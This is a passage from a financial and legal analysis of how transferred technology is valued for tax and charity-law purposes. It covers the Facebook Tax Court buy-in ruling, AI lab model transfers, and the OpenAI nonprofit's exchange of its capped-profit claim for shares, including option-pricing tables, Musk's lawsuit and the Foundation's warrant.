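The original 17.7% rate already allowed for the risk that Facebook would miss its $10 billion forecast. The accounting firm KPMG had added six percentage points for that risk to reach 17%, and another firm then added 0.7 points for foreign risk. The Tax Court kept this rate even though it had removed the doubtful $1.9 billion from the forecast. It acknowledged the flaw and relied on the range of other estimates. An appraiser who copied the 17.7% without that supporting evidence would be counting the same risk twice.

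### Changing one input at a time

A simplified model shows how much each input matters. Suppose the foreign rights bring in a surplus of $362 million in the first year, after the subsidiary's costs and ordinary profit. The surplus grows by 25% a year until the tenth year and by 3% after that. At a discount rate of 17.7%, the rights are worth $7.8 billion, about the same as the court's price.

| Change | Price |
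|---|---|
| None | $7.8 billion |
| Facebook's discount rate, 19.36% | $6.7 billion |
| The IRS's discount rate, 14.44% | $11.2 billion |
| Long-run growth of 5% | $8.5 billion |
| "Other" revenue included | $11.2 billion |
| Only existing technology counts, and its share of the surplus falls to zero over four years | $0.8 billion |

The "other" revenue adds 23% to sales in 2013 but much more to profit, because Facebook had planned almost no costs for it. If the rest of the business kept half its revenue as profit, the extra $1.9 billion would raise profit by 43%. The table assumes the same increase in every year. Using both of the IRS's inputs gives a price of $16 billion, about two-thirds of the way from the court's price to the IRS's.

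The last row shows what Facebook's price would have been under the Veritas approach. Asset life affects the price far more than any of the inputs the experts spent most of the trial on.

### Why the court ignored the market price

Newlon defended his inputs by pointing out that they valued the whole of Facebook at about $30 billion, close to the value implied by what investors were then paying for its shares. Pugh gave this no weight. The 2009 rules allow a method based on market value only for companies with regularly traded shares, and Facebook didn't list until 2012. Pugh also noted that share prices often differ from the value of a company's future earnings.

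The market evidence suggests a higher price than the court's. The IRS expected 53.5% of the benefits of future technology to arise abroad, and that share of $30 billion is about $16 billion. The comparison is rough because the $30 billion is after tax, the buy-in is before tax, and the subsidiary keeps a return for its own work. Goldman Sachs expected less revenue than the court did and used a higher discount rate, 20%, but still valued the whole company at $47 billion. The bank assumed that investors would pay $97 billion for Facebook in 2014. An appraiser estimating fair market value could hardly have ignored this evidence.

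Facebook, by contrast, complained that the price was too high even under the court's method. It argued that independent investors would join such a risky project only if they expected more than an ordinary return. Pugh answered that an extra gain for the subsidiary would be a loss for the parent, and that a fairly priced investment earns only its discount rate.

Bloomberg Government's *Facebook Mostly Loses on Intangibles Valuation in Tax Court* fairly describes the outcome of the legal arguments, because the court upheld the 2009 rules and the IRS's choice of method. But the court's price of $7.8 billion was only about a tenth of the way from Facebook's figure to the IRS's. The court estimated that price with an interactive version of Newlon's model and left the exact calculation to the two sides. Facebook also has a separate case about 2011 and 2013. Appeals would normally go to the Ninth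 Circuit, which decided Amazon's appeal.

### Existing code or the whole business

In all three cases, the main question was whether the subsidiary should pay only for existing technology or also for the advantage it gives in developing later versions. Suppose a company's existing programs will earn $100 million abroad before they become obsolete. Later versions will earn another $1 billion there, and the subsidiary will pay $200 million towards developing them. All of these are present values.

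If the buy-in covers only existing programs, the price is $100 million and the subsidiary keeps a surplus of $800 million. If it covers the whole business, the price is $900 million and the subsidiary keeps only an ordinary return.

Companies say that the higher price makes the subsidiary pay for later versions twice, but it doesn't if the appraiser first subtracts the $200 million, as the income method does. Their better argument is that the subsidiary risks its own money on research and should be able to profit. The IRS replies that $200 million would buy an outsider far less, because an outsider would start without the code, the engineers or the customers.

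An appraiser could try to value that advantage directly. If an independent company would have to spend $500 million to develop equally good versions from scratch, the advantage is worth up to $300 million. The buy-in should then be at most $400 million, a limit that neither of the simpler approaches gives.

The ruling in Facebook's case fell between the two approaches. Judge Pugh counted all the growth that Facebook expected from advertising and its virtual currency, including growth that depended on technology it hadn't yet built, but excluded products that nobody had identified, because a parent company can't contribute "an abstract expectation of innovation". But investors pay for such expectations, and most of a frontier lab's expected value may come from products that nobody can yet describe.

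### Model weights that last a few months

Suppose a lab gives an Irish subsidiary the foreign rights to its best model. The model earns a $1 billion surplus there in the first quarter, then $750 million, $500 million and $250 million as newer models replace it, and nothing after that. At a discount rate of 17.7%, those rights are worth $2.3 billion.

The foreign business is worth $27 billion if the lab keeps replacing its models and the business earns a surplus of $4 billion a year, growing by 3% annually, after the subsidiary has paid its share of training costs. Raising the discount rate to 30% lowers the value of the business by $12 billion, to $15 billion, but lowers the value of the single model by only $0.1 billion.

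A lab making such a transfer today couldn't rely on the narrower approach in Veritas and Amazon. In 2017 Congress added goodwill and "workforce in place" to the list of intangible property, for tax years starting after December 2017. The 2009 rules also cover any resource that should help to develop later versions. Labs can use an existing model to write code or produce training data for its successor. If that saves the subsidiary $500 million in training costs, the transfer price should include the saving even if the lab withdraws the old model from sale.

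A court might also treat an AI lab's user data differently. Pugh found that Facebook's user data had helped engineers decide what to build but hadn't created the technology. Facebook therefore had to charge for its user relationships as an aid to selling, not to development. That distinction would be harder to draw for a lab that trains its next model directly on users' conversations.

The Facebook ruling still gives labs an argument for a lower price, because it excluded revenue that no existing asset or identified product could explain. A lab could argue that most of its revenue in the distant future is of this kind. The IRS could answer that a general-purpose model is itself the source of products that nobody has thought of yet. No court has decided between those arguments.

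### Tax rules that permit hindsight

Congress worried in 1986 that unrelated companies rarely sell their most valuable technology, which leaves tax officials with nothing to compare a price to. It required payments between related companies to be "commensurate with the income" that the technology produces. For cost sharing, the 2009 rules apply this by letting the IRS compare what a subsidiary has earned with what it invested:

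Return ratio = present value of its actual profits / present value of its investment

The IRS may generally reopen the price if the ratio of the subsidiary's earnings to its investment falls outside a range from two-thirds to 1.5. The investment includes the buy-in and the subsidiary's share of development costs. A subsidiary that invested $10 billion and earned $12 billion is within the range, but one that earned $18 billion is not. Exceptions include one for extraordinary events that nobody could have foreseen.

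Facebook argued that the range should protect it because its subsidiary's ratio never exceeded the upper limit between 2010 and 2016. Using the IRS's inputs and price, Facebook calculated that the ratio was below two-thirds in each of those years. These low ratios are weaker evidence against the IRS's price than they seem, since a growing business spends first and earns later. Pugh ruled that the range doesn't protect a company whose original price was wrong. The IRS has a separate power to make periodic adjustments, which it hadn't used in this case.

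The OECD, whose guidelines on such prices many countries follow, adopted a similar approach in 2015 for "hard-to-value intangibles". These are assets that had no reliable comparisons and a highly uncertain future when the company transferred them. Tax authorities may treat the later results as presumptive evidence that the original price was wrong. The company can rebut this by producing its original forecasts and showing either that it weighed the possible outcomes reasonably or that the gap between forecasts and results had an unforeseeable cause. The transfer is also exempt if that gap would change the price by no more than 20%.

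The best argument for these rules is that the company knows much more about its technology than the tax authority does, and has a reason to write cautious forecasts. If it knows that officials will compare its forecasts with the results, it has less to gain from forecasting too low. Independent companies also sometimes agree to adjust a price later, as the sellers of Syntimmune and Celgene did.

The main argument against them is that only the tax authority can reopen the price. Suppose technology has a 10% chance of being worth $10 billion and a 90% chance of being worth nothing, so a fair price is $1 billion. If the authority raises the price to $10 billion after a success but gives no refund after a failure, the subsidiary pays $1.9 billion on average. Each adjustment might look reasonable, since the authority only examines technology that succeeded.

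A success can still justify a smaller correction, because it is some evidence about the original odds, as it was for SIGA's drug. If officials thought the chance was equally likely to have been 1% or 10%, a success raises their best estimate from 5.5% to 9.2%. That supports raising the price by about two-thirds, whereas treating the success as certain from the start would raise it to about 18 times the original.

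A royalty on sales avoids much of this problem, because the subsidiary pays a lot only if the technology succeeds. The two companies still have to set the percentage in advance. For an AI lab, they would also have to decide how long the royalty lasts and whether the subsidiary owes it on sales of a new model that the old one helped to train.

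## OpenAI's nonprofit exchanges its claim on future profits, 2019 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it moved its research into a new company, and in return for the technology the charity received a claim on future profits that depended on success even more than a royalty would have. The charity would get very little unless the company became enormously profitable, and almost all the profits beyond that point. In October 2025 the charity exchanged this claim for 26% of the company's shares, which OpenAI valued at about $130 billion. The law entitled the charity to fair value for its claim, but OpenAI has not published all the terms an outsider would need to calculate that value.

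### A cap for investors and the rest for the charity

By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced a company in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which gave it the residual claim, the right to whatever is left after all other claimants are paid. The first investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment. In an example from Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion.

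OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. The nonprofit's board also controlled the company, and only directors without a financial stake in it could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity.

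Later investors negotiated their own caps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits", apparently for new investments, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Two years later, The Information reported that investors' maximum payouts could rise by 20% a year starting in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023). OpenAI had not acknowledged the increases. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, already doubted in 2019 that the caps would matter. She wrote in an email that year, which GeekWire found in court records, that Microsoft's cap was "larger than 90% of public companies".

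If OpenAI had sold its technology to a foreign subsidiary, tax rules would have required it to calculate a buy-in payment. No comparable price for the 2019 transfer has come to light. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* treated the value and ownership of the nonprofit's intellectual property as open questions. Neither can be determined from the nonprofit's accounts. Its 2024 tax filing, published on ProPublica's *Openai Inc* page, shows total assets of $14.7 million. The stake the nonprofit received in October 2025 was worth almost 9,000 times as much, so the filing can't have recorded the claim on future profits at close to its market value.

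### The duty to get full value

A charity may sell its assets, but a buyer who wants them for private gain must pay full market value, as Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* explains. Otherwise a board friendly to the buyer could give them away. A charity has no shareholders to object to a low price, so state attorneys general act for its beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

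The charity lawyer Rose Chan Loui told 80,000 Hours that such conversions have precedents. In the 1990s, several of California's nonprofit health plans became for-profit companies. Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, in 1993, and at first offered about $100 million for charitable purposes. After regulators and consumer groups objected, it agreed to endow two new foundations with more than $3 billion. When another plan, Health Net, converted in 1992, a new foundation received $300 million and most of the shares in its holding company, so the foundation also gained when the business grew.

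The Blue Cross case shows that a first offer can be a poor guide to value, but the asset there was much easier to price. WellPoint had traded shares and an established insurance business, and no cap determined where the charity's claim began. OpenAI had no traded shares or profits, and its nonprofit had a claim on future profits above a cap, which were the hardest to forecast.

The nonprofit's board also had to bargain with a company led by Altman. An earlier board had fired and then reinstated him in November 2023. Loui told Transformer that people generally saw the remaining directors as friendly to Altman. She and two colleagues had already written that protecting the charity's interests was "likely to be a heroic task".

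### The residual claim as a call option

The nonprofit's claim worked like a call option, which is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, called the strike. The strike was the total that investors and employees could receive, so the claim would pay much only if the company became worth more than that.

One figure for that total, $272 billion, comes from columnist Matt Levine's *Who Owns OpenAI?* (Money Stuff, 2024), which used the Wall Street Journal's account of who would get OpenAI's profits. The first $194 million would go to early investors. Microsoft would get 75% of the next $17.3 billion, and early investors and employees would get the rest. After that, Microsoft would get 49%, employees and other investors another 49%, and the nonprofit 2%. Once Microsoft reached its cap, all further profits would go to the nonprofit.

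Levine didn't know the cap, so he assumed that Microsoft could receive ten times the $13.75 billion it had invested, or $137.5 billion. He calculated that it would reach this sum when total profits were about $272 billion. Critics later quoted the $272 billion as an estimate of the old profit cap, but it depends entirely on his assumption. Documents described by The Decoder offer some independent support for the figure. Under their terms, Microsoft would receive $92 billion in profit plus its $13 billion back, and other investors would receive up to $150 billion, for a total of up to $255 billion.

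The table compares the old claim with 26% of the shares, ignoring the nonprofit's 2% of earlier profits and any later sales of shares:

| What the company turns out to be worth | Old claim, fixed caps | Old claim, caps raised 20% a year for ten years | 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $0 | $0 | $52 billion |
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
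| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $8.3 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With fixed caps, the shares are better for the charity if the company ends up worth less than about $368 billion, and the old claim is better above that. If the caps rose 20% a year for ten years, the old claim would pay only if the company were worth more than $1.68 trillion, and the break-even point would rise to about $2.3 trillion. So whether those increases were real matters as much to the charity as the size of the original caps.

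In October 2024, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion. If someone had bought the whole company for that price and paid everyone under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received only its 2% of the profits above $17.5 billion, or about $2.8 billion. But the nonprofit didn't have to sell that day. The Black-Scholes formula gives a rough idea of what it was worth to wait ten years, assuming an interest rate of 4%:

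| Company value today | Volatility | Nonprofit's claim, fixed caps | Nonprofit's claim, caps rising 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $157 billion | 30% | $50 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $157 billion | 60% | $99 billion | $46 billion |
| $157 billion | 90% | $131 billion | $101 billion |
| $500 billion | 60% | $404 billion | $254 billion |

At 60% volatility and with fixed caps, the nonprofit's claim, which covered most of the value in good outcomes, is worth $99 billion of the $157 billion. That leaves $58 billion for everyone whose return was capped. Changing the strike affects the claim's value less than one might expect. The claim is worth $101 billion if the caps total $255 billion, and still $61 billion at a strike of $1 trillion, because much of the option's value comes from outcomes far above either level.

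These numbers are illustrative, and an appraiser couldn't defend any of them in court without the contracts. OpenAI hasn't disclosed each investor's cap, how the caps applied to employees, or whether it adopted the 20% increases and for whom. Public reports also don't make clear how the $6.6 billion raised in October 2024 would have ranked against older claims. The formula assumes a single payout after ten years, but OpenAI might have started distributing profits earlier or never distributed any. The $157 billion valuation came from investors who expected the caps to disappear, so it may overstate what the company was worth with the caps in place.

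### Competing prices for the charity's stake

Press reports in 2024 and early 2025 put the nonprofit's likely compensation at $30 billion to $40 billion. Transformer cited $37.5 billion, and Levine cited a report that the nonprofit would get at least a quarter of the company, a stake worth about $39 billion at the October valuation. Valuation experts couldn't tell Transformer whether the nonprofit was owed closer to $1 billion or $100 billion.

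Loui found one clue in a tax filing, where the nonprofit reported having no "controlled entities". She took this to mean that it was entitled to at most half of the company's future profits, which would limit its financial stake to $78.5 billion. However, the nonprofit's share would depend on total profits, because it had a claim to 2% of one tier and 100% of the next. It would receive under 2% if profits were $157 billion and 73% if they were $1 trillion. The filing may reflect how OpenAI applied a tax definition more than what the claim was worth.

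Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now ran a rival, offered the nonprofit $97.4 billion in February 2025, and OpenAI's board turned him down. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI Nonprofit Buyout* suggests the offer may have been a ploy, since an honest board would find it hard to reject $97 billion and then accept $40 billion from its own chief executive.

The bid was still some evidence of value, but much weaker evidence than an actual sale. Musk may have expected the board to refuse. A rival might also pay extra to combine the two businesses or remove a competitor, and fair market value would exclude that premium. The offer covered control as well as future profits. A charity can reasonably refuse a high price from a buyer who would use the asset against its mission, but it then has to show that its alternative serves the mission better. Musk's figure is close to the $99 billion in the table only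 by coincidence, because the table assigns no value to control.

The highest estimates start from the value of AGI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes the journalist Garrison Lovely, who uses the economist Anton Korinek's estimate that AGI could be worth between $1.25 quadrillion and $71 quadrillion to the world. With Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share, the company would be worth $30.9 trillion, almost all of which would go to the nonprofit under the old terms.

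Mowshowitz calls this calculation "deeply silly", but agrees that most of the money OpenAI might earn lies in futures where its profits exceed $1 trillion. An appraiser can include such a future without treating it as the forecast. At $30.9 trillion, the old claim pays about $22.6 trillion more than 26% of the shares. At a 12% discount rate, a 1% chance of receiving that difference in ten years is worth about $73 billion today, and a 0.1% chance is worth about $7 billion. The old investor documents added a complication by warning that it might be hard to know "what role money will play" in a world with AGI.

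### Who gained from the exchange

In October 2025, with OpenAI valued at $500 billion, the nonprofit received a 26% stake and a warrant that could give it more shares after a very large rise in the share price. Microsoft got a 27% stake worth $135 billion, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. That left 47% for employees and other investors.

Levine's assumptions make it possible to compare these stakes with what the old terms would have paid. The middle column uses the same ten-year wait, 60% volatility and 4% interest rate as before, with fixed caps:

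| Holder | Old terms, sale today | Old terms, payout in ten years | New shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | $233 billion | $405 billion | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | $138 billion | $50 billion | $135 billion |
| Employees and other investors | $129 billion | $45 billion | $235 billion |

Microsoft's new stake was worth about as much as the maximum it could have received under this version of the old terms, and the new stake has no cap. The other holders gained even more, but part of their $235 billion is a return on money that some of them had invested recently on the understanding that the caps would be removed.

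The bargaining over Microsoft's share was unusual because a more valuable OpenAI justified a smaller percentage for Microsoft. Levine calculated that Microsoft was due 73.5% of OpenAI's lifetime profits if they totaled $10 billion, but less than 14% if they totaled $1 trillion. This gave Microsoft's bankers a reason to be pessimistic about OpenAI, and OpenAI's bankers a reason to predict astronomical profits. A prediction of astronomical profits would also have justified a larger share for the nonprofit.

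Microsoft also had a stronger bargaining position than its claim on profits alone would have given it. According to GeekWire, it held an effective veto over changes to OpenAI's structure. It gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, as Fortune (2025) reported. An appraiser who used Microsoft's 27% stake to value the nonprofit's claim would first have to separate the value of the profit share from the value of the veto and these contracts.

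Mowshowitz estimates that the nonprofit lost more than $250 billion. That is close to the $275 billion difference between the table's figures of $405 billion and $130 billion, but the difference falls to about $125 billion if the caps were rising by 20% a year. He also suggests that the loss could exceed $500 billion, which is possible only if the whole company was worth more than the $500 billion at which investors then valued it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group he quotes, argues that the nonprofit was already entitled to most of OpenAI's future cash and gave up "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars".

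### A smaller share of a better-funded company

OpenAI defends the exchange by arguing that the charity's old claim was on a company that could no longer raise the money it needed. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying with all its legal obligations. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control and shares proportionally in any increase in the company's value. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, argued that this arrangement gives the foundation a direct route to large resources before AGI arrives, instead of a payout that might never come.

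A charity can gain by accepting a smaller share of a more valuable company. In Astral Codex Ten's example, an AI company is worth $30 billion under nonprofit control and $100 billion without it. The charity exchanges its $30 billion asset for 40% of the new company, a stake worth $40 billion, and the other holders gain too.

Whether this happened at OpenAI depends on how much the old structure reduced the company's value. The Foundation's stake is worth $130 billion if the company is worth $500 billion without profit caps. In an immediate sale under the old terms, the company would have had to sell for about $397 billion for the nonprofit to receive as much. On that basis, the nonprofit gained if the old structure reduced the company's value by more than a fifth.

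The test is harder to pass if the nonprofit could have waited. Under the ten-year option calculation, a claim with fixed caps is worth $130 billion when the company is worth only about $195 billion. If the caps rise by 20% a year, the company has to be worth about $310 billion for the claim to be worth that much. For OpenAI's argument to work, rising caps would have had to reduce the company's value by at least 38%, and fixed caps by more than 60%.

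There is some evidence that the structure discouraged investors. Experts quoted in *OpenAI may have exceeded the limits of its split corporate structure* (Beaty, 2024) thought the arrangement might no longer work for a company of OpenAI's size. Investors in the October 2024 round could demand their $6.6 billion back, with 9% interest, if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years. OpenAI expected to use up $115 billion of cash through 2029, according to Obsolete. Levine adds that ordinary shares would have been harder to sell because buyers would first have had to work out what Microsoft's unusual claim was worth.

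Mowshowitz answers that OpenAI could have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the old caps. He also doubts that the refund clause was much of a threat, because nobody who had bought at a valuation of $157 billion would want their money back when the company was worth $500 billion. His reply is good on the 2024 investors but less convincing on the money OpenAI still had to raise, since new investors would care how much of its profit older claims could absorb.

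The two sides also disagree about control. Before the deal, Karen Blackistone, an investment firm's general counsel, told Transformer that she saw no duty for a buyer to pay for control separately from the charity's financial stake. Loui and the UCLA law professor Jill Horwitz told Transformer that they thought the charity had to receive compensation for everything of value it lost, including control.

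OpenAI avoided most of that question by keeping the nonprofit in control. But control is worth less if the nonprofit never uses it. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) also described the nonprofit as in control only in name, and reported concerns that OpenAI was misusing charitable tax exemptions.

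### What the attorneys general decided

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent more than a year on her review and hired the investment bank Moelis as an independent financial adviser. One of her stated aims was to ensure that the deal treated the nonprofit fairly, "both financially and in terms of access to OpenAI's technology". She then issued a statement of no objection. Her office's announcement includes no valuation of the old claim and no explanation of why 26% was enough.

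California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied more openly on OpenAI. Based on OpenAI's representations, he agreed in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) not to object to the deal. One of those representations was that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The memorandum states that he relied solely on information from OpenAI and its advisers, and that his position depends on that information being accurate. It doesn't set a price or bind anyone else who might challenge the deal.

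Neither official therefore ruled that $130 billion was the fair value of what the nonprofit gave up. An attorney general who doesn't object has decided not to fight a transaction, and may accept any price within a wide range. A court asked to set the value would have had to choose a figure and give reasons, as the judges in the SIGA and Facebook cases did.

They did obtain detailed terms on control. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and on safety matters the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The company must also give the nonprofit the research, technology and staff support it reasonably needs, free of charge. That support has value beyond the $130 billion, but nobody has published an estimate.

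### Musk's claim for up to $134 billion

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, and in January 2026 he sought up to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. His lawyer Steven Molo argued at trial that the donations had created a charitable trust and that the turn to profit had breached it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

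The sum came from his expert witness, the financial economist C. Paul Wazzan, who estimated what the defendants had wrongly gained:

| Defendant | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $65.5 billion | $109.4 billion |
| Microsoft | $13.3 billion | $25.1 billion |
| Total | $78.8 billion | $134.5 billion |

Musk's side compared him to an early investor in a start-up, who can earn many times the original investment. Musk had supplied about 60% of OpenAI's first funding, helped to recruit staff, introduced the founders to useful contacts and lent the project his reputation. The expert counted all of these contributions in his calculation. His low estimate for OpenAI equals about half of the Foundation's $130 billion stake, and his high estimate 84%.

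OpenAI and Microsoft asked the judge to exclude the analysis, calling it unverifiable and unprecedented. They objected that an award based on it would move billions of dollars from a nonprofit to a donor who had become a competitor. A donor, unlike an investor, has no right to a share of the profits. Even if Musk had invested his $38 million on the terms of OpenAI's first capped round, he could have received at most $3.8 billion, or 100 times his investment. The analysis's high estimate is about 3,500 times what he gave.

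The comparison with an investor also leaves out the difficult question of what OpenAI would have achieved without Musk. Providing 60% of the early money doesn't make him responsible for 60% of the company's value a decade later, after Microsoft has put in more than $13 billion and thousands of people have worked on the products. If other donors would have stepped in, and OpenAI would have had four-fifths of its present expected value without him, his contribution to the Foundation's stake would be $26 billion. If he was indispensable, it could be the whole $130 billion, but the other indispensable founders could claim the same amount, and their shares would add up to several times the total.

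On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The verdict form covered only the time limits, according to The Decoder (2026), so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise or what that would have cost.

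Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested the appeal would be difficult, because when the time limit expired was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. If Musk won on that point, a court would still have to decide whether OpenAI was liable before deciding what his $38 million was worth.

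## Two holders of concentrated AI stakes: the OpenAI Foundation and the FTX estate

The shares that OpenAI's nonprofit received in October 2025 made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the nonprofit's tax filing, which valued its interest in OpenAI at about $167 billion on 31 December 2025. Of this, $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to OpenAI shares.

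Neither the Times passage nor EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) explains how the two figures were calculated. The equity figure is fairly easy to check. If the Foundation still held 26% of OpenAI, $140.2 billion implies that the company was worth $539 billion, 8% more than in October.

Investors soon paid much more. As of June 2026, OpenAI's latest valuation was $852 billion (Garfinkle, 2026, *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*). That included $122 billion of new money, so the older shares were worth $730 billion. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake fell from 26% to about 22% but rose in value to $190 billion. An appraiser checking the filing would have to judge how much of that rise a buyer could have foreseen on 31 December.

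### A right to more shares in 2040

The $26.8 billion is much harder to check. It presumably refers to the Foundation's warrant, the only right to further shares that OpenAI has described. OpenAI says the Foundation gets "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which takes growth of 16.6% a year. The further the price is above a set level when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation receives. If the price reached twenty times its starting level in 2035 but fell to nine times by October 2040, the Foundation would apparently get nothing.

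OpenAI hasn't published the number of shares, the exact set price, or what happens if another company buys OpenAI before 2040. Rolfes (2026), in *An Eye on OpenAI*, points out that investors can't estimate their own dilution without the share count, and expects OpenAI's prospectus to leave it out. Mowshowitz doubts that OpenAI would honour the warrant. That is speculation, but the Foundation would have to enforce its rights against a company with mostly the same directors.

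OpenAI has also described the trigger in two ways. *Built to benefit everyone*, the announcement by its chair (Taylor, 2025), refers to a "valuation milestone", while the published terms refer to the share price. If OpenAI doubled its share count by selling new shares, a tenfold rise in its valuation would be only a fivefold rise in its share price.

The Black-Scholes formula can price an illustrative version. Suppose the holder may buy one share in 15 years at ten times today's price, and the interest rate is 4%. The last column shows a more generous right, under which the holder gets the share free if its price is above that level. Both values are fractions of today's share price:

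| Volatility | Right to buy at ten times today's price | Free share if the price is above that level |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The two rights differ most, proportionally, just above the threshold. If the share ends at 11 times today's price, a holder with the right to buy it at ten times today's price gains an amount equal to today's price, while a holder who receives the share free gains 11 times that amount.

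OpenAI's description fits the right to buy better. Companies often settle such rights by handing over only enough shares to cover the gain. For each share covered, that would be half a share if the price had risen twentyfold and almost nothing if it had risen slightly more than tenfold. But The Information reported in 2025, citing a person involved in the talks, that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached $5 trillion. At that valuation, ten times October's, a right to buy at ten times the price would be worthless. The real terms may therefore be closer to free shares, or the set price may be lower than it appears.

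The filing's $26.8 billion isn't enough to determine the number of shares either, which also depends on the assumed volatility. If the warrant is a right to buy at ten times October's price, it covers shares equal to about 24% of OpenAI's present total at 40% volatility, 10% at 60%, and 7% at 80%.

These values come almost entirely from extreme outcomes. At 60% volatility, the formula gives only 3% weight to futures in which the share price rises more than tenfold, but those futures account for two-thirds of a share's present value. The final share price in those futures averages 42 times today's, which would make OpenAI worth about $21 trillion even if it issued no new shares. An appraiser could reasonably argue that 60% is too high for a 15-year period because a company's volatility falls as it matures. Using 40% volatility instead cuts the warrant's value by about 60%.

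OpenAI's accountants may already have made these choices. Zitron reports in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the company's audited 2025 accounts include a $41.55 billion loss from changes in the fair value of convertible interests and a warrant liability, but he doesn't say who holds the warrant. If the Foundation holds it, the accountants needed a share count and a volatility to value it, and a regulator could ask for both.

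### How much of the old claim the warrant replaces

The warrant partly makes up for the nonprofit losing its old claim on all profits above the investors' caps. The table compares the warrant with that claim in 15 years' time, using Matt Levine's estimate that the caps total $272 billion. It assumes that OpenAI issues no other shares and that the warrant covers shares equal to 10% of the present total. The table's figures are in trillions of dollars.

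| OpenAI's value | Old claim, fixed caps | Old claim, caps rising 20% a year | 26% of the shares | Warrant, as a right to buy | Warrant, as free shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 29.7 | 25.8 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

If the old caps were rising by 20% a year, they would reach $4.2 trillion after 15 years. The old claim would then have started to pay at about the same level as the warrant, and at $6 trillion the new package would be worth roughly as much as the old one. Above that, the Foundation would have kept every extra dollar under the old terms, but it now keeps about 36 cents of each. If the caps were fixed, the new package is worth less than half as much as the old one in all four rows.

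The warrant's present value, $26.8 billion in the filing, supports the same conclusion. It covers only about a tenth of the estimated gap between the old claim and the new shares if the caps were fixed ($275 billion), and about a fifth if they were rising ($125 billion).

Taylor's argument that the nonprofit gets its resources before AGI arrives may hold for the shares, but the warrant can't pay anything until 2040.

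In a July 2026 commentary, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy argue that a court or regulator could order OpenAI to transfer more equity to the Foundation, because no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation got fair value. OpenAI says that independent financial advisers advised the Foundation's board, but it hasn't published a valuation from them. Aguilar and Bracy, who belong to a coalition critical of the deal, also report that California's attorney general has confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. A further transfer is too uncertain to count for much in a valuation today.

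### Why $167 billion can't be spent

The Foundation can't spend the warrant, and its equity is in a company that consumes cash instead of paying dividends. Rolfes reports that OpenAI doesn't expect positive cash flow until 2030. To make large grants before then, the Foundation has to sell shares, borrow against them or give them away.

The Foundation's shares were worth about $190 billion at the last known price, and no one has ever sold that much stock at once. Anthropic's listing in November 2026, the largest in history, raised less than $120 billion even including the accompanying private sale. Until OpenAI lists, the Foundation also has to find private buyers. After a listing, US securities rules would generally limit a controlling shareholder's open-market sales in any three months to 1% of the company's shares or one week's average trading volume, whichever is greater. At 1% a quarter,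 a 22% stake would take five and a half years to sell. A registered public offering could be faster.

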